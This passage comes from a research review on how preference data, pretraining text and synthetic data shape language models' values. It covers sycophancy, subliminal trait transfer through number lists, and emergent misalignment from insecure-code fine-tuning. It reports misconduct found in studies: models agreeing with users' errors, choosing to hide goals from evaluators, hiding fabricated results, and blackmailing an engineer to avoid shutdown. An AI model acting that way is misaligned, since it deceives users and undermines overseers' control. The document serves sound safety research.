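Bharadwaj and colleagues also tried to correct the reward models. They took Skywork pairs in which neither answer had a given feature, and GPT-4o rewrote the rejected answer to add it. The new pair kept the original chosen answer as the preferred one, so a model that relied on the feature would get the pair wrong. They then trained the reward models further on 500 to 1,000 such examples for each feature, in some cases with a few hundred ordinary pairs mixed in. The table shows the changes in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals:

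| Feature | How often models chose it | How often models disagreed with people |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Jargon | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to +11.0) |
| Structure | −10.0 (−20.2 to +0.2) | +4.7 (−5.4 to +14.9) |
| Flattery | −7.9 (−22.8 to +6.9) | +3.8 (−11.0 to +18.7) |

Average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed. Only the improvements for vagueness and jargon are large enough to rule out chance. For structure and flattery, which the models had not been choosing more often than people did, the extra examples may have slightly increased disagreement. A developer who added such examples without first asking people what they prefer could therefore push a model away from a preference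 its users share.

The test may also overstate how well the repair worked, because GPT-4o made both the new training examples and the test pairs, using many of the same rewriting instructions. The reward models could have learned to recognise GPT-4o's way of adding jargon instead of jargon in general. The team did not train an assistant against the repaired reward models, so the effect on the answers users see is unknown.

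### Flattery in preference labels

Of these five features, flattery has the most direct bearing on values, because a model that agrees with whatever the user believes gives up some honesty. Researchers call this sycophancy, and many have blamed it on the people who label the data. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023), an early source for that view, fitted a logistic regression to the helpful part of Anthropic's dataset and found that matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of which answer annotators preferred. Annotators also favored truthful answers, so they were not simply choosing praise over accuracy.

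That study did not ask whether the user was right. Agreeing with a correct statement isn't flattery, and a dataset full of sensible users will make agreement look popular. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, took this into account. A model graded nearly 42,000 examples from three datasets, judging both how valid each user's claim was and how far each answer agreed with it. The table shows how often the preferred answer was the more or the less agreeable of the two. The last two columns give the difference between those rates, in percentage points, for two kinds of claim:

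| Dataset | More agreeable | Less agreeable | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful and Harmless | 35.5% | 24.9% | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 19.8% | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 14.3% | +4.1 | −2.3 |

In the remaining pairs, the two answers were equally agreeable. Annotators of Anthropic's data favoured agreement mostly where the user had a point. The exception is Chatbot Arena (later renamed LMArena), where visitors who made an unsound moral or interpersonal claim quite often voted for the answer that agreed with them. This fits Movva and colleagues' finding that the site's voters also disliked refusals.

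Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that their results weaken the simple story that human feedback teaches models to flatter. They add that a model could still learn too broad a lesson from labels that reward agreement for good reasons. The arithmetic from the structure example shows why this could matter. Excluding ties, the more agreeable answer won about 59% of the time in Anthropic's data and 52.5% in Community Alignment. If a reward model treated agreement as good in itself, and the assistant started out equally likely to give either kind of answer, with β = 0.1 the share of agreeable answers would rise to about 97% using Anthropic's data and 73% using Community Alignment. A good reward model would do better by learning when agreement is appropriate.

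Shapira and colleagues tested how well public reward models distinguish correcting a user's mistake from giving in to it. They used factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or disputes a right one. For each question, they had a model write 64 replies that gave in to the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. The replies that gave in received the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. On those questions, picking the highest-scoring of several replies made the assistant agree with the error more often, and the effect grew with the number of replies to pick from.

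As a fix, the same paper proposes subtracting a penalty from the reward when an answer endorses a false belief, just large enough to keep such answers from becoming more common than they were before. The hard part is detecting agreement reliably, since an answer can endorse a view through what it leaves out. Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that labels are more biased when the same person writes the prompt and chooses the answer, because people who hold a mistaken belief will tend to reward answers that share it. Nobody has tested this yet, but a dataset's makers could easily record whether one person did both.

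### Flattery without flattering labels

Model judges can also reward flattery because of the criteria that developers give them. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write scoring rules for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The rules for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". For each of 20 values, the team trained one copy of a small Llama model against a judge that followed the rules for that value, and another against a judge that followed rules for the opposite value. After 1,000 steps, the first group agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of tests and the second in 36.9%. The difference was small, but it had grown steadily during training and was in the same direction for all 20 values.

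The team had picked those values because they seemed likely to cause the problem, and 20 random ones gave differences in both directions. The result shows that scoring rules can produce flattery, but not how often they do. It still supports publishing the rules along with the labels, because a reader could have spotted the line about contentious corrections before training began.

A model may learn sycophancy even when the labels in its preference data don't favour agreement. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) traces sycophancy in Olmo 3 to the DPO stage, although the preference pairs are neutral. Six other algorithms that learn from preferred and rejected answers produced as much sycophancy or more. Removing up to 60,000 of the pairs that seemed most responsible had little effect.

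Other models acquire the habit earlier. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar et al., 2026) compared 13 versions of open models at different stages of training. Each model answered a multiple-choice question, and the user then replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." Base models mostly kept their correct answers. Every version with later training gave up correct answers more often than its base model did, even when both started out equally confident. In the Tülu 3 family, the model gave in most often after supervised fine-tuning, and DPO reduced the problem. In OLMo 2, an earlier release from the makers of Olmo 3, the problem grew at every stage.

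The models in this comparison have only 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the test covers a single objection. But preference labels are unlikely to explain the Tülu result, because that version had not yet been trained on any. The example answers are a more likely source, as they were for WildChat's neutrality.

Yao and colleagues measured a second kind of deference, in which the question includes someone's opinion about the answer. Every base model already moved towards the suggested answer, and moved further when the opinion came from a professor than from a stranger who was usually wrong. Later training often widened these differences but seldom changed their order, so this form of deference must come from pretraining.

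## Do values absorbed in pretraining survive later training?

Yao and colleagues' comparison can't show which text taught base models to defer. To find that out, researchers have to change part of a corpus, train a model on it, and check whether any difference in behavior remains after further training turns the model into an assistant.

Early experiments did only the first part of this. *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* (2023) continued the pretraining of two older models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on six partisan collections of text. The models' political scores generally moved in the direction of the text's leaning. Left-leaning Reddit posts took RoBERTa's score on social issues from 2.97 to −3.03, where lower scores are more liberal. Text from after January 2017, when Trump took office, pushed models further from the centre. But these experiments did not turn the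 models into assistants, and a real corpus mixes text of every leaning. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) starts from real training sets instead, using language models to classify their documents as left, neutral or right.

### Four models that read different things about AI

Tice, Radmard and colleagues went further in *Alignment Pretraining*, which follows models from pretraining to preference optimization. They hypothesize that text about AI can be self-fulfilling. A model prompted with "You are an AI assistant" has to predict what such an assistant would do. Its corpus includes novels, news and technical papers in which AI systems deceive people or resist being shut down, so it may predict that the assistant will do the same.

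The team compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on 500 billion tokens of web text and 50 billion tokens of midtraining data. The unfiltered model was trained on the unaltered text. For the filtered model, a blocklist removed any document with a term such as "Skynet", "OpenAI" or "RLHF", and any document that combined a word like "robot" with one like "kills" or "dangerous". This removed 9.3% of the pretraining data, which the team replaced by repeating other documents. The blocklist was deliberately broad, so it also removed some text that had little to do with AI, such as a podcast transcript that mostly advertised a course on networking.

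The other two models got the unfiltered text plus synthetic documents, which made up about 1% of their tokens. One model's documents showed AI systems behaving badly in high-stakes situations, while the other's showed them behaving well and explained why they had rejected the alternative. The documents included news articles, research papers and plot summaries.

The team tested the models on 4,174 questions that each describe a situation and offer two actions. In one, the model is designing its own successor and can either give it the goals its developers specified or make it loyal to the model's own goals while hiding this from evaluators. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 2,671 of the questions from sources such as blog posts and podcasts. The synthetic documents cover the same situations as these questions, with roughly 2,800 documents of each kind per question. The other 1,503 questions came from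 textbook chapters and had no matching documents, so they test whether a lesson carries over to new situations.

All four models then went through the same supervised fine-tuning and DPO, on data from Olmo 3. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action, with no system prompt in the last two columns:

| Model | Article questions, base model | Held-out questions, base model | Article questions, after post-training | Held-out questions, after post-training |
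|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% | 35% | 29% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% | 31% | 25% |
| Bad examples added | 51% | 40% | 27% | 19% |
| Good examples added | 9% | 6% | 13% | 10% |

The good examples had a large effect, and most of it lasted. On the article questions, the base model trained on them scored 36 points below the unfiltered one. After post-training the gap was 22 points, or 29 when the prompt said "You are an AI assistant", which is closer to the wording used for the base models. The effect also extended to the held-out questions. Filtering had a smaller effect, and its advantage on the article questions shrank from 14 points to 4, or to 10 with the AI assistant prompt.

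The results for the bad examples are harder to explain. The examples made no difference on the held-out questions. After post-training, the model trained on millions of documents about misbehaving AI chose the misaligned action less often than the unfiltered and filtered models. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to target in post-training.

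If so, the timing of the exposure matters a great deal, because the same kind of document had a lasting effect when it came late. The team also trained models that saw the synthetic documents only in midtraining, or only in an extra billion tokens of training at the very end. These are the rates for the article questions:

| When the documents appeared | Bad examples, base model | Bad examples, after post-training | Good examples, base model | Good examples, after post-training |
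|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throughout | 51% | 27% | 9% | 13% |
| Midtraining only | 67% | 45% | 6% | 24% |
| At the very end | 74% | 46% | 1% | 15% |

Bad examples introduced late in training also affected answers to the held-out questions, raising the base models' rates to 60% and 68%. Both late versions used about 500 million synthetic tokens, less than a tenth of the amount in the models trained on such tokens throughout. The share of a corpus that shows AI behaving badly is therefore a poor guide to its effect unless one also knows when in training it was used. But the team trained each version only once, at a cost of about $35,000, so some of the odder differences could be due to chance.

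### What a choice between two actions can show

A model that guesses between two options will choose the misaligned one half the time, so the unfiltered model's 45% and the 51% after training on bad examples both indicate almost no preference. The drop to 9% mostly reflects a new preference for the good option, since the model had hardly any preference for the bad one to lose. Only the base models trained on bad examples late in the process, at 67% and 74%, clearly favoured the misaligned action.

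The team presented each question in both orders and averaged the results, so a model that tends to pick whichever option comes first would also score near 50%. The unfiltered model showed this tendency most strongly, so some of the difference between its score and the filtered model's may come from how it handled the format.

The added documents also closely resembled the test. Fiction, such as a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a loyal AI companion, worked much less well than documents about the situations in the questions. On a standard personality test, the four base models differed little in traits such as agreeableness. They differed more in traits such as narcissism, but post-training removed most of that difference. The models seem to have learned something fairly specific from the documents about how an AI should act in the dilemmas that safety researchers discuss.

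It is also unclear how much that lesson would add to a better model. Olmo 3 7B, which was trained on none of these documents, chose the misaligned action 15% of the time on the article questions, almost as rarely as the model trained with good examples throughout.

Fine-tuning the finished assistants on another 728 million tokens of Python code and multiple-choice questions barely changed their rates. But when Tice and colleagues fine-tuned the models on harmful advice about medicine, money or extreme sports, all four became broadly misaligned, and none of the changes to the corpus consistently prevented this. They acknowledge that their questions are simplistic and measure a model's inclination, not what it would do in a long task with tools. The models were too weak for a more realistic test.

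### A persona written into the web text

In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) added the values to ordinary web pages. They wrote a constitution of 35 articles on subjects such as honesty, privacy and the use of power. A language model then read part of each selected page and wrote a short first-person comment on it based on those articles. Each comment followed the same marker that later opened the assistant's turns in conversation. About 10% of documents got a comment, including every document that a classifier had rated as harmful. The comments averaged 53 tokens, so they made up only about 0.55% of the training text.

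The team trained five versions of a 3-billion-parameter model on the same 500 billion tokens. One was a standard model, and another learned nothing from the harmful documents. The other three were trained on the comments throughout pretraining, only in midtraining, or in both. The team then gave all five the same supervised fine-tuning on 300,000 conversations, whose answers the comment-writing model wrote to fit the constitution.

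The comments seemed to do very little before fine-tuning, so testing only the base models would have missed most of their effect. On a test where one of four options follows the constitution, the model that saw comments throughout scored 52.1% before fine-tuning and the standard model scored 49.3%, a difference that could easily be chance. After fine-tuning, the model that saw comments scored 66.7% and the standard model 55.2%. A second test used dilemmas in which an AI can choose a risky action, such as hiding fabricated results in a drug trial. The standard model chose the risky action more often than the model that saw comments, by 2.8 points before fine-tuning and 18.2 points after it.

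The difference in the dilemmas also depended on the fine-tuning data, appearing only when the team used answers written to fit the constitution rather than the original answers from the source datasets. The comments therefore made the model more responsive to later training of the same kind. This is a weaker form of survival than in *Alignment Pretraining*, where the effect lasted through post-training unrelated to the added documents.

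A further experiment gives more direct evidence that something carried over from pretraining. Minder and colleagues removed every fine-tuning example that cited a particular article of the constitution, and did this separately for five articles. The model trained on comments throughout still cited the missing article at 21% of its usual rate on average, while the standard model never cited it. The first model could only have learned of that article in pretraining. Citing an article is easier than acting on it, so this result doesn't show that the model would follow the article.

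Later training on 60,000 chemistry examples made every version do worse on both tests, though the models that had seen comments throughout kept their lead. Mixing in 3,000 of the earlier safety examples restored most of the lost performance.

These are small models, and the team trained each version once. At 1.7 billion parameters and 100 billion training tokens, the advantage on the dilemmas was only 2.2 points. The team takes the jump to 18.2 points at the larger size as a sign that the benefit grows with scale, but two sizes are not enough to establish a trend. Both tests again offered fixed options, and on the constitution test the models chose the first letter about 95% of the time. The team corrected for this by rotating the options and adding up the probabilities. It also audited the dilemma dataset's labels and found only 42.8% clearly correct, but excluding the doubtful ones did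 not change the ranking of the five versions.

The two studies had different results for midtraining. Tice's team got most of the benefit from documents that appeared only near the end. Comments added only in midtraining did not help Minder's models with the dilemmas, though they did help the models resist attempts to trick them into harmful answers. One possible reason is that Tice's documents described the situations in the test, or ones much like them, and a model can learn such answers late. Applying general principles to unfamiliar dilemmas may take more practice across more kinds of text. Nobody has tested this explanation by swapping the two kinds of document.

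### Concern for animals, and how it faded

A smaller experiment found much less persistence. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) studied concern for animals partly because ordinary assistant training rarely addresses it, which makes the effect of added data easier to see. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite generated roughly 2,500 documents in the style of institutional reports that presented attention to animal welfare as something that comes naturally to a helpful, honest and harmless AI.

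The researchers trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on documents like these and another on questions and answers about animals. They then asked 26 open questions on subjects such as farming and urban planning. A language model judged each written answer on up to 13 points, including whether it considered the animals' interests and offered ways to reduce harm. The table shows the average scores as the researchers added ordinary instruction examples unrelated to animals:

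| Unrelated examples added | Trained on documents | Trained on questions and answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8% | 40.4% |
| 2,500 | 47.9% | 41.7% |
| 5,000 | 52.2% | 51.7% |

The 36-point advantage had disappeared after 5,000 examples, far fewer than real post-training uses. The paper nevertheless claims gains that "survive subsequent conventional fine-tuning". This comparison doesn't support that claim, but another experiment gives it some support. Models trained on the animal documents showed more compassion towards people than models trained on documents about urban density, both before and after further fine-tuning, though the test had only 15 questions.

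The initial advantage is also hard to interpret. The first model learned from 5.12 million tokens about compassion. The second, trained on questions and answers, learned from 0.19 million because only the answers count in that kind of training. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite judged the answers. In a separate comparison, documents written by the same model led to a score of 46.7%, against 37.3% for documents by Grok-4-Fast and 38.4% for those by Claude Haiku 4.5. The researchers attribute this to better data, but the judge may have given higher scores to answers that resembled its own writing.

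Brazilek and Tidmarsh suggest that their result differs from Tice's because they started with a model that was already an assistant. That can't be the whole explanation, because ordinary supervised fine-tuning also greatly reduced the scores in another of their experiments, which started from the base model. The amount of data may matter more, since even Tice's late versions were trained on about 100 times as many synthetic tokens. The form of the test may also matter more, since a model that has just been trained on short, everyday answers may stop bringing up animals even if it would still choose the kinder of two options.

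### Leanings that reward models inherit

Pretraining can also influence an assistant indirectly, through the reward model, which developers usually build from an existing language model. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the starting model's leanings remain in the reward model's scores.

In exhaustive token search, a reward model scores every token in its vocabulary as an answer to a question such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" This finds the best and worst one-token answers exactly, without sampling. Researchers applied the method to ten leading reward models, some built on Meta's Llama and some on Google's Gemma, using 54 versions of the question, half of which asked about the worst thing instead. They then compared how the models ranked 263 words that psychologists associate with agency (achieving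 one's own goals, as in "success" and "freedom") or communion (relationships with others, as in "love" and "friends").

Reward models built on Llama ranked agency words higher than reward models built on Gemma did, and ranked communion words lower. The pattern reversed for questions about the worst thing. When one developer trained a Llama model and a Gemma model on the same preference data, the Llama model's top-ranked answers were variants of "Freedom" and the Gemma model's were variants of "Love". The difference is one of degree, since both families had more communion words than agency words among their top ten answers on average. Gemma models averaged five communion words and no agency words, while Llama models averaged 3.7 and 2.3.

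The same split appears in the language models that such reward models are built from. Llama 3.2 3B gave relatively high probabilities to agency words and Gemma 2 2B to communion words, in both their base and instruction-tuned versions.

To find the largest differences without choosing words in advance, the team used the idea behind DPO, that the ratio between two models' probabilities implies a reward that would turn one into the other. In practice, the largest ratios come from junk tokens that neither model would ever write. The team therefore multiplied the logarithm of each ratio by the token's average probability:

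score(y) = ½ × (p(y) + q(y)) × (log q(y) − log p(y))

Here p is Gemma's probability for the token and q is Llama's. Suppose Gemma answers "Love" 40% of the time and Llama 10%. The score is 0.25 × ln(0.10/0.40), or −0.35. If a junk token's probability is one in a billion under Gemma and one in a trillion under Llama, the logarithms differ by much more (−6.9), but the score is only about −0.000000003.

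For the question about the greatest thing, "Freedom" scored highest among more than 85,000 tokens, and "Love" scored second lowest, just above a formatting symbol. Christian and colleagues compared 21 pairs of instruction-tuned Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models, from 1 to 70 billion parameters. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in every pair, and the gap generally grew with model size.

### How much preference data closes the gap?

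The team then trained its own reward models from Llama 3.2 3B Instruct and Gemma 2 2B, with identical data and settings. With about 77,000 pairs from Skywork, the difference in how the two models ranked agency and communion words was widest at the start, narrowed for about the first third of training, and stopped narrowing before it closed.

From a second collection, the team drew sets of about 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 and 106,000 pairs. The gap between Llama and Gemma shrank as the sets grew, and it took roughly 100,000 pairs to largely remove it. The source of the pairs mattered little. But even 100,000 pairs did not close the gap between either model and one built on Qwen, which favoured communion more strongly than Gemma did. Another team's reward models still showed a striking gap after more than 630,000 pairs, though that team's training method is designed to preserve some of the base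 model's abilities and may have preserved its leanings too.

Preference data may change these leanings slowly because few pairs contrast an answer that stresses freedom with one that stresses love, but the study did not measure how often the pairs differed in this way.

It also can't show what created the leanings. Training two reward models identically from different bases is a controlled test of the choice of base model, but not of pretraining data. The developers of Llama and Gemma have not disclosed their corpora, and the two families also differ in vocabulary, model sizes and training methods, any of which could have contributed. By contrast, Tice's and Minder's teams changed a known part of the corpus and kept the rest of the training the same or nearly so, which makes the text the likely cause. They could do this only with models far smaller than today's leading ones.

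The scores also cover only one-word answers. Earlier work by some of the same researchers found similar patterns in longer answers, but nobody in this study trained assistants against the two kinds of reward model to compare their advice.

### Does this contradict the evidence on fine-tuning?

Bhatia and colleagues concluded that supervised fine-tuning largely sets the stances a model expresses, but they say they did not study pretraining's role, and their result does not rule out a lasting effect from it. They measured how each model changed during fine-tuning, whereas the corpus experiments compared models that had the same fine-tuning. Suppose two base models give neutral answers 20% and 40% of the time, and fine-tuning raises these figures to 60% and 80%. Fine-tuning has moved each model by 40 points, and the 20-point difference from pretraining is still there.

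The subjects also differed. Fine-tuning on WildChat directly teaches a stance on topics such as immigration. The safety examples in Tice's post-training mostly dealt with toxic language and dangerous requests, and the team notes that they did not target deception or power-seeking by an AI. Leanings from pretraining may last longest on topics that later data barely covers. This would also explain why reward models keep their leanings on love and freedom. It does not explain why unrelated examples erased the advantage in the animal study, or why Minder's models needed matching fine-tuning before their leanings appeared on the dilemmas.

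The strongest evidence that values from pretraining persist comes from models choosing between fixed options, whereas Bhatia's team classified free-form answers. The animal study also used written answers, but its main effect faded quickly. It is therefore fairly well established that text about AI can change which option a small assistant picks after ordinary post-training, but much less certain that it changes what the assistant writes in response to an open question.

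Tice's team has released its models, so researchers could combine the two kinds of measurement with little extra work. They could turn the scenarios into open questions, fine-tune each model on WildChat, and record both its written answers and its choices at regular intervals. This test would still leave out the long reinforcement learning that leading developers now use, as did the work by Tice's and Minder's teams.

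## Can data that looks harmless change what a model values?

Anyone who read Tice's documents about well-behaved AI systems could have guessed how they would influence a model, but reading some other datasets gives no hint of their effect. The clearest examples come from experiments with random numbers and computer code.

### A preference carried by numbers

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a language model can pick up a trait from another model's writing even when that writing is unrelated to the trait. They called this subliminal learning and published a later version of their paper in *Nature* in 2026. Their main experiment uses two copies of the same model. One copy, the teacher, gets a system prompt (instructions that come before the conversation) telling it that it loves owls. It then continues lists of random numbers, and a filter discards every reply that contains anything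 except correctly formatted numbers. According to *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026), this removed 23% to 38% of the data. The other copy, the student, trains on the remaining lists and never sees the system prompt. When asked for its favourite animal, the student names owls more often than it did before training.

Cloud and colleagues trained another student on numbers that the same model wrote without the owl prompt, to check whether any list of numbers would have had the same effect. They also found the effect when the teacher wrote code or step-by-step reasoning, and when the trait was a tendency to behave harmfully.

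In *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) repeated the animal experiment on small public models. Each teacher wrote 30,000 lists of numbers, and the team used 10,000 of them to train five students. The effect appeared again and was stronger for politicians than for animals. A Qwen student trained on the control numbers named Donald Trump in about 0.06% of its answers, compared with about 78% for one trained on numbers from a teacher with a Trump prompt.

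But the effect varied with the animal, the model and the type of data. Qwen students whose teachers favored elephants, dogs or tigers named those animals less often than the control student did. Gemma students changed less than Qwen students, and Ministral students hardly changed. Chess moves transmitted preferences more weakly than numbers did, perhaps because many were illegal and added noise.

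A person reading the number lists would not have noticed the trait. Researchers trained a simple classifier to distinguish the lists of a teacher model with a preference for pandas from the control lists, and it scored 0.53, where 0.5 is chance. The same numbers, such as 123 and 678, were unusually common in both sets. A more powerful classifier might do better.

Testing the student only for the expected trait can also miss part of the change. Qwen students trained on animal lists gave a proper one-word answer only about half the time, compared with 99% for the control. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that students often pick up other traits related to the teacher's.

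### Why would numbers carry a love of owls?

A model uses the same parameters for everything it writes, so training it on one kind of answer can change another. Suppose a model has only two parameters, a and b, both starting at zero. Its fondness for owls is a + b, and the numbers it writes depend only on a. Training one copy, the teacher, to love owls raises both parameters to 1, which gives it a fondness of 2. A second copy, the student, starts from zero and is trained to imitate the teacher's numbers, which raises its a to 1. Its fondness for owls rises to 1 as a result, even though its training data never mentioned owls.

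In a student with a different design, the numbers might still depend on a, while fondness for owls is b − a. This student would copy the same numbers equally well, but its fondness for owls would fall.

The same reasoning works for billions of parameters if the changes are small. Let d be the teacher's change in parameters, and let J be the matrix that converts a small change in parameters into a change in the model's outputs on the training prompts. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by Jd. A small training step that reduces the squared difference moves the student's parameters by a positive multiple of JᵀJd. To see whether this step points the same way as the teacher's change, we multiply the two together:

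d · (JᵀJd) = |Jd|²

A squared length can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher, whatever the prompts are about. If d was a small step in the direction that most increases love of owls, the student's love of owls increases too, unless d didn't change the teacher's outputs (Jd = 0). The proof requires the student and teacher to start from the same parameters. Otherwise the gap between their outputs isn't Jd, and copying the teacher could move the student in any direction.

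This argument doesn't show how large the effect will be after thousands of training steps. It also doesn't directly cover a teacher that only received a system prompt, since its parameters never changed. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for that case in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. As a model processes and generates text, it computes long lists of intermediate numbers called activations. They found that the owl prompt acts much like a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers added to those activations. They estimated the vector by recording the teacher's activations with the trait prompt and with a neutral one, then averaging the difference.

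They then tested whether the vector transmits the trait. When they removed it from the teacher's activations but left the prompt in place, students trained on the resulting numbers acquired almost none of the trait. When they removed the prompt and added the vector instead, the students acquired the trait. Training had also shifted the students' activations in nearly the same direction, and undoing that shift removed more than half of the trait. It seems that a student can match the numbers of a shifted copy of itself by learning the same shift, which then also affects what it writes about animals.

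The explanation also predicts which traits will transfer. For four of 16 animals (raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs), adding the vector to an untrained Qwen model never made it name the animal, and Qwen students did not learn those preferences from numbers either.

It could also explain why transfer usually fails between unrelated models, because they represent the same concept as different directions in their activations. Adding the right vector to Qwen made it better at predicting its own number lists, but adding Olmo 3's version of the vector to Olmo 3 made it worse at predicting Qwen's lists. The vectors did improve prediction between two versions of Olmo 3 7B.

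### How fragile is the effect?

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argue that subliminal learning depends on training with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves a model's original parameters unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. The size of this set depends on a setting called the rank. The transfer was strongest at moderate ranks and disappeared when the researchers trained all of the model's parameters. Blank and colleagues also found subliminal learning only with LoRA.

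The effect also depended on the system prompt used in training and testing. In one experiment, a Qwen model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training on numbers from a teacher model that favored wolves. The training used Qwen's default system prompt. Afterward, the model mentioned wolves in 50.4% of answers when tested with the same prompt, but in only 12.9% when tested with no system prompt.

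Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is an unstable way to pass on behaviour, which is reassuring for large developers who train all of a model's parameters. But LoRA is a common way to adapt public models with little compute, and someone who uses it and keeps the default system prompt throughout would meet the conditions in which the effect was strong. Cloud and colleagues also found the effect in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and OpenAI has not disclosed how that service trains models.

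### What the name of the writer can reveal

Suppose a company downloads 10,000 solved coding exercises that Qwen2.5-7B generated under a system prompt giving it a strong political preference. The company's engineers read every exercise and find nothing wrong. If they use LoRA to fine-tune Qwen2.5-7B on the exercises, the resulting model may share that preference, but a Gemma model fine-tuned on the same files probably won't. The engineers can't predict this difference from the content alone, because the files are identical in both cases. If they had a record of which model generated the exercises, they could at least recognize the risk, which depends on how that model is related to the one they are training.

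For this purpose, the record would have to include the exact version and system prompt of the model that wrote the data, not just a name like "Qwen", and whether anyone had fine-tuned that model beforehand. If the model had learned from synthetic data, the record would also need to cover the models that produced that data. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* studied how traits pass down chains of models, each trained on the previous one's output. Traits that reached the first student model faded only slowly after that.

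The model that selected the data may matter as well. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes a related method in which the teacher model writes none of the data. Instead, it is given a prompt describing a trait and scores existing preference data, and the student is trained on the examples that agree with the teacher's scores. A complete list of who wrote each answer would still omit the teacher's role in selecting them.

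A developer can learn only what to check from even a detailed record. The record can't show whether the trait has passed to the student, or what the trait is if the system prompt is missing. The developer could test the model that wrote the data for unusual preferences, use a student from another model family, or screen the data by its effect on a model's internal activity, a method that a later section covers.

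Olmo 3 can learn GPT-4.1's tone or stances from the answers it trained on, because those traits are visible in the text. Subliminal transfer, in which a model learns traits that are not visible in the text, is unlikely between the two models because they do not share a base model.

### The same code for a different reason

Subliminal learning depends on who wrote the data, while emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues described in 2025, depends on what the user asked for. They fine-tuned models on coding conversations in which the assistant's code contained security flaws. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes how the models then wrote insecure code, as expected, but also gave toxic answers to general questions unrelated to programming. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, a public coding model.

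In two controls run by Betley and colleagues, secure code did not have this effect, and neither did insecure code when the user wanted it for teaching. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) points out that the harmful and harmless versions use nearly identical words but differ in implied intent. A programmer who checked only the code would find the same flaws in both insecure-code datasets and have no reason to expect different results.

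One explanation is that fine-tuning teaches a model what kind of character it is playing. Suppose a model assumes that the assistant in a conversation is helpful with 99% probability and malicious with 1%. A malicious assistant puts security flaws in its code 90% of the time, and a helpful one does so 1% of the time, by accident. If a user asks for ordinary working code and gets flawed code, the probability that the assistant is malicious rises to

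(0.01 × 0.90) / (0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.01) = 0.48

or 48%, and a second example raises it to 99%. But if the user asks for flawed code to use in a security course, a helpful assistant would supply it as readily as a malicious one. The same answer then leaves the probability of malice at 1%. Training does not carry out this calculation explicitly, but it does adjust the model to make the observed answers more likely, and a more malicious character is one way to do that.

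*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* tested this idea by examining a model's activations. It found a small set of directions that were common to harmful data from four unrelated subjects and already existed before fine-tuning. Suppressing these directions during fine-tuning cut broadly misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero. Adding them to the original model, without fine-tuning, produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. This is good evidence that harmful fine-tuning strengthens something the model already had. The paper also found that spreading a fixed amount of bad data over more subjects made the broad misalignment worse, so bad examples spread thinly across a dataset are not necessarily safer than the same number concentrated in one part.

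Other findings fit this account without proving it. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that the harm varies between test questions, and that a model's activations before the narrow fine-tuning predict where it will appear. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) objects that explanations of this kind depend on complicated and subjectively defined changes to a model's internal representations. It instead compares the original model's representations to assess whether the spread of harmful behaviour would be surprising given those representations.

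*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) summarises the field in November 2026. Researchers have found emergent misalignment in many model families and sizes, and with several fine-tuning methods, but they still disagree about why it happens. Reported rates can change substantially when a different judge scores the same answers. Some measurements also fail to separate misalignment from a general loss of ability, so a model that has only become worse at answering may count as misaligned. The 27.7% figure is therefore more useful for comparisons within its own experiment than as an estimate of how often such models misbehave.

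The teaching control matters to people who reuse data. Suppose someone publishes conversations from a security course, and another developer shortens the requests to "write a login page" to save space. The answers are the same, but a model trained on the new version may learn something different about the assistant that wrote them. A record of changes to the data since its release would need to mention the shortened prompts.

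### Learning from advice to other people

Fine-tuning on a narrow subject can also improve a model's behaviour elsewhere. Anthropic had found that Claude Opus 4 and other models sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, compared several kinds of training data that might prevent this. They tested Claude Sonnet 4 in three scenarios, involving blackmail, sabotage of research and framing someone for a crime. The table shows the average rate of misconduct:

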